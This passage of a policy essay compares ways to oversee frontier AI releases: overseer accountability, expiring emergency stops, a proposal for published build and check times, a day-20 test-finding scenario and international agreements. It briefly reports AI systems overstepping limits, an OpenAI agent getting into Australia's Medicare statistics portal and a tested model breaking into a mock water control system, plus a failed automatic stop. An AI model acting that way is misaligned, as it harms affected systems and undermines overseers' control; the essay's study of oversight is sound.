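When the board recommends a change to the Department of Transportation, the department has 90 days to say whether it will comply and give its reasons. An AI overseer could easily accept the same duty. Protecting the investigators is harder. President Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although by law a president can remove members only for causes such as neglect of duty.

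### Secrets that legislators can see

An overseer can't publish a method for attacking a power station, but it can show the method to a few legislators. The United States handles covert operations in a similar way. A president who approves one must put the decision in writing within 48 hours and normally tell the intelligence committees of Congress before the operation begins. In extraordinary cases, the president can tell only eight senior members. Accountability of this kind therefore adds only the time needed for a briefing and some paperwork.

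These committees can question officials and cut budgets, but their members can't easily warn the public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any data on millions of Americans. "No, sir," Clapper replied. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was false, but he couldn't say so. The public found out in June, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of phone records.

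Britain has a committee of Parliament for the same purpose, but the prime minister can influence when its reports appear. The committee gave Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He didn't clear it before the December election, and it came out the following July.

The NSA already answers to the intelligence committees, so Congress could ask them to examine how the agency decides which AI models the June order covers. The committees would need advisers who understand AI tests, and a fixed date for publishing an unclassified summary so that no official could hold it back until after an election.

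### What ARIA gained from secrecy

Some people think a public body can move faster if it doesn't have to answer outsiders' questions. Britain tried this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious, risky research and is modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency. The 2022 law that created ARIA exempted it from the usual rules on public purchasing and from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask most British public bodies for the records they hold.

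Ministers argued that ARIA should be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act so that its small staff could spend their time on research instead of answering requests. The information commissioner, newspaper publishers and the Campaign for Freedom of Information objected. Critics pointed out that the act already protected commercial secrets, and that ARIA would be spending £800 million of public money. The campaign also noted that DARPA, which has no such exemption, received only about 50 requests in a year.

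Fifty requests would not have slowed ARIA much. A body like ARIA can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours, so 50 requests would need at most 900 hours of searching, about half of one employee's working year, plus the time spent deciding what to withhold. Answers are normally due within 20 working days, so a request wouldn't hold up an urgent decision either.

ARIA's start was slow for other reasons. The government set aside money for it in March 2020, but Parliament didn't pass the law until February 2022. The first choice for chief executive withdrew before starting, and the agency opened in January 2023. Being open to information requests didn't stop Britain's AI Security Institute from starting within months, though the comparison is imperfect because the institute didn't need a new law.

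ARIA is still subject to some checks. The National Audit Office examines its accounts, ministers appoint its chair and can give it instructions on national security, and it reports to Parliament every year. People can also request records about it from its parent department or from the universities it funds. From these checks, the public may learn where the money went but not why an applicant was rejected. That gap would matter more at an AI overseer, whose decisions could keep a company's main product off the market.

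A private overseer wouldn't need an exemption from the American freedom of information law. The law doesn't cover FINRA or the PCAOB, because both are legally private, and it wouldn't cover the planned Standards Authority. Congress or the authority's own rules could require it to publish its decisions and reasons, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

### Expiry dates and protected jobs

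If a power has an expiry date, the overseer must justify it again to keep it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers but set many of them to lapse at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, which suggests that legislators find it easier to renew a power than to reconsider it. A deadline in 2015 had more effect, giving legislators an occasion to change the law in response to Snowden's leaks. Three powers lapsed on 1 June, and the next day Congress restored them in a law that also ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

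An expiry date probably works better for a single order than for a whole law. When an American federal court grants an emergency order without hearing the other side, the order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to a longer period. An order halting an AI model could lapse in the same way. The overseer would then have to produce better evidence within two weeks, and an official couldn't keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

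Whoever decides on an extension needs a secure job. Britain's chief public auditor, the comptroller and auditor general, serves one ten-year term, which only a vote of both houses of Parliament can end early. The head of the GAO in Washington has a 15-year term that only Congress can cut short. Removing either of them would require a public argument. Requiring several people to agree on a candidate slows appointments but doesn't delay urgent decisions.

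In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't give executive power to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), because Congress can remove that official. The president can now dismiss almost anyone who does hold such power. One solution is for an official whom the president can dismiss to sign the stop orders, and for the GAO to examine them afterwards and publish what it finds. The GAO would need more people who can judge AI tests.

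A private body can write similar protection into its rules. FINRA's board picks its own public governors. This keeps ministers and member firms out of the choice, but it also means that board members mostly answer to one another. Requiring a published reason for any dismissal would help, and so would letting a court review the dismissal.

### Four requirements and two clocks

Most of these arrangements need a law or a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to begin by publicly answering three questions, which they can do on their own. Who inside the company can say no? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

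An answer counts only if it contains four things:

- the name of a person who owns the decision;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will;
- a number that someone else can measure;
- a stop that someone has used or has tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that nobody has.

The number they find most revealing is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. A count of stops is harder to interpret, because many stops could mean either that the supervisor is watchful or that the laboratory is careless. The fourth requirement would also reveal failures. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI would have had to report that it had used its automatic stop and that the stop hadn't worked.

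Rosenbacke and colleagues want laboratories to publish two durations for each new generation of model. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review whose contents it fixed beforehand. Suppose a laboratory builds one model in 90 days and outsiders check it in 60, then the laboratory builds the next in 50 days while the check takes 70. If the laboratory begins training a third model before the second check ends, it carries unanswered questions into the new model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this review debt.

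They treat it as a warning sign when checking takes longer than building, but they don't claim that a model becomes dangerous at that point. Each laboratory should therefore also say in advance what it must finish before it takes the next step. A laboratory could still cheat by starting the first clock late or asking for a very narrow review, so they would eventually have an outside supervisor keep both clocks and audit the records.

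Their Appendix B describes an independent body that would judge whether companies' answers met the four requirements. It would have five to seven members, none from a laboratory or fund that it judges. Members would serve three-year terms, and only a majority vote of the others could remove one. The body would publish its first judgements within eight weeks of the deadline for answers, with each organisation's reply printed unchanged beside the judgement. It would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

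Participating laboratories and large investors would fund the body through what the plan calls a levy, although joining would be voluntary. Two years of funding would have to be in place before the first judgement, so no contributor could punish an early judgement by withholding money. No contributor could supply more than 20% of the budget. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only laboratories to join, they could cover at most 60%, and investors, who may own shares in the laboratories, would have to provide the rest.

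The plan is also inconsistent about what the body would do. Appendix B says it would only judge answers, and would not regulate, set standards or evaluate models. But elsewhere in the paper, it defines what counts as a complete review and decides whether to extend an emergency stop. Those tasks need technical staff and legal protection that a panel of five to seven people wouldn't have.

The proposal is untested, and nobody had founded the body when the paper appeared in October 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues list 50 older safeguards, from juries to stock market halts, as illustrations and accept that these don't prove the design would work for AI. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if laboratories took up the idea. The publication step is still worth trying because it costs little and would show fairly soon whether any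 company was willing to name the person who can say no.

### A dangerous finding on day 20

A developer hands over a new model for a 30-day review, and on day 20 the testers find something alarming. What happens next depends heavily on who employs them. The example rests on these assumptions:

- the developer plans to release the model on day 31;
- the model has broken into a mock water company's control system without help;
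- a second team confirms the result by day 22;
- the developer thinks the test was unrealistic and doesn't want to wait.

A government institute can report its findings to its minister and the developer on day 20, but only the developer can delay the release. In the United States, though, another agency might step in with powers meant for something else, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5. Taxpayers pay for the tests. The institute issues no order for the developer to appeal, and legislators can question the minister only about what the institute found and whom it told.

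Under a law that requires approval before sale, a statutory regulator could formally refuse approval on day 22, and the developer could appeal to a court or a special board. The law would have to say that a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so it could ask questions on day 22 but would probably have to wait until the model was on the market before restricting it.

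If Congress made membership of the self-regulatory organisation compulsory and required a federal official to confirm any stop within 24 hours, the body could recommend a stop on day 22 and have it confirmed on day 23. Its staff would have to keep the finding from members who compete with the developer and would gain from the delay. The planned Standards Authority has announced no such power to stop a release, so one of its members could resign on day 22 and release the model on day 31 anyway.

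A nonprofit or commercial evaluator can warn the developer on day 20 and, if its contract allows, tell the public. METR gave companies a week's notice of its spring report, so a public warning with similar notice might appear on day 29. It would have to leave out the details of the attack, and the developer could dispute it or end the evaluator's access. The right to publish may also be in doubt. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), a Turkish article, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered.

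| Body | Who can delay release | How soon | Who pays for the review | Who can challenge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | The developer | Day 20, if it agrees | Taxpayers | No formal appeal; legislators can question the minister |
| Regulator that approves models before sale | The regulator | Day 22 | Developers, through fees or a levy | The developer, before a court or appeal board |
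| Regulator with recall powers (EU) | The developer before release, the regulator after it | Day 31 or later for an order | EU budget | The developer, in the EU Court of Justice |
| Self-regulatory organisation under a federal agency | A federal official, on the body's advice | Day 23 | Member firms | The developer, before the agency and then a court |
| Self-regulatory organisation without a supervisor | The developer | Day 20, if it agrees | Member firms | The developer, by leaving |
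| Nonprofit or commercial evaluator | The developer | Day 20, if it agrees | Donors or clients | The developer, by disputing the report or ending access |

A careful developer would wait in all these cases, so the choice of body matters most when the developer is confident, careless or short of money. Leaders of the largest laboratories accept that someone else should have this power. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reports that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei have each published a plan for a single body that could restrict access to a model, though they disagree about how much power the US government should have over it.

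Suppose a regulator with the power to stop a release also borrows the quick review from aviation and the 14-day limit from the courts. It orders a stop on day 22 and publicly announces the order. The developer objects by day 24, when a committee of legislators sees the secret evidence. A reviewer rules by day 29. If the developer wins, it can still release the model on day 31 as planned. If it loses, the stop continues until day 36, when the regulator must confirm it with fuller evidence or let it lapse.

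If the testers had made the same discovery on day 29, the order would have come on day 31 and the ruling by day 38. A false alarm would then delay the release by about a week. Testers should therefore start with the tests most likely to block a release. The developer would also have good reason to give testers full access from the start, because slow access makes a late discovery more likely.

In every row of the table, the developer has some way to resist a delay, but nobody has a clear right to challenge a decision to let the model go ahead. An overseer could decide on day 22 that the result was acceptable, and the public might never hear of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the supervisor to record and review its decisions not to act. They cite Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the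 bank collapsed in 2023. Staff who disagree with a decision should be able to record their objections there too. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for such objections, which can take place after the decision so that it doesn't cause a delay.

### People in other countries

A decision about releasing a model can affect people in every country where the model is sold, and most of them have no vote in the country that made the decision. After the suspension of Fable 5, Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that European users had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no say in it and no right of appeal. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was glad that American officials had recognised the danger but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous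 to ignore*.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call countries together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

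Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the statement on the first day. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them. The statement is not binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it doesn't define the capability levels or create the institution.

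CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that around 400 people from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in an open letter on 13 October for an international body to set containment standards for models that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a register of serious security incidents, which would eventually become public. Until the standards exist, the signatories want developers to keep new frontier models physically disconnected from outside networks.

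A shared register would help because a weakness that looks like an accident in one country may be part of a pattern. An international body to enforce containment is harder to justify. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter and blames the recent incidents mainly on poor engineering. The letter partly supports his view, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. National regulators can already punish bad security, and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But the EU's law doesn't protect people in Kenya, one of the countries that signed the September statement.

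Nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies signed a later agreement, the Paris Declaration of 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public collection of them. The developers among them promise to have ways to shut down models within their control, including during training. They also promise to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets them keep deciding who gets access. The signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX.

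Britain also wants to use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate common principles for frontier AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to act as an "honest broker". The article says this is likely to cause further disagreement with President Trump.

Aviation has a more modest way to include foreigners. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed can take part. A country whose citizens died can send an expert. The investigators must let the main participants comment on the draft report and, if asked, publish any comments they reject. Ethiopia left the American comments out of its final report on the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash, so the US National Transportation Safety Board published them itself.

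Under a similar rule for AI, Australia could have led an investigation into the OpenAI agent that got into its Medicare statistics portal, with American officials taking part. Hearing from foreign experts would not have delayed any emergency order, because the investigation would come afterwards. But the aviation rules rest on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, including the United States and China. Neither country appears on the published lists of signatories to the September statement or the Paris Declaration. Australia would therefore need either OpenAI's consent to see evidence held in California or an Australian law that made cooperation a condition of doing business in Australia.
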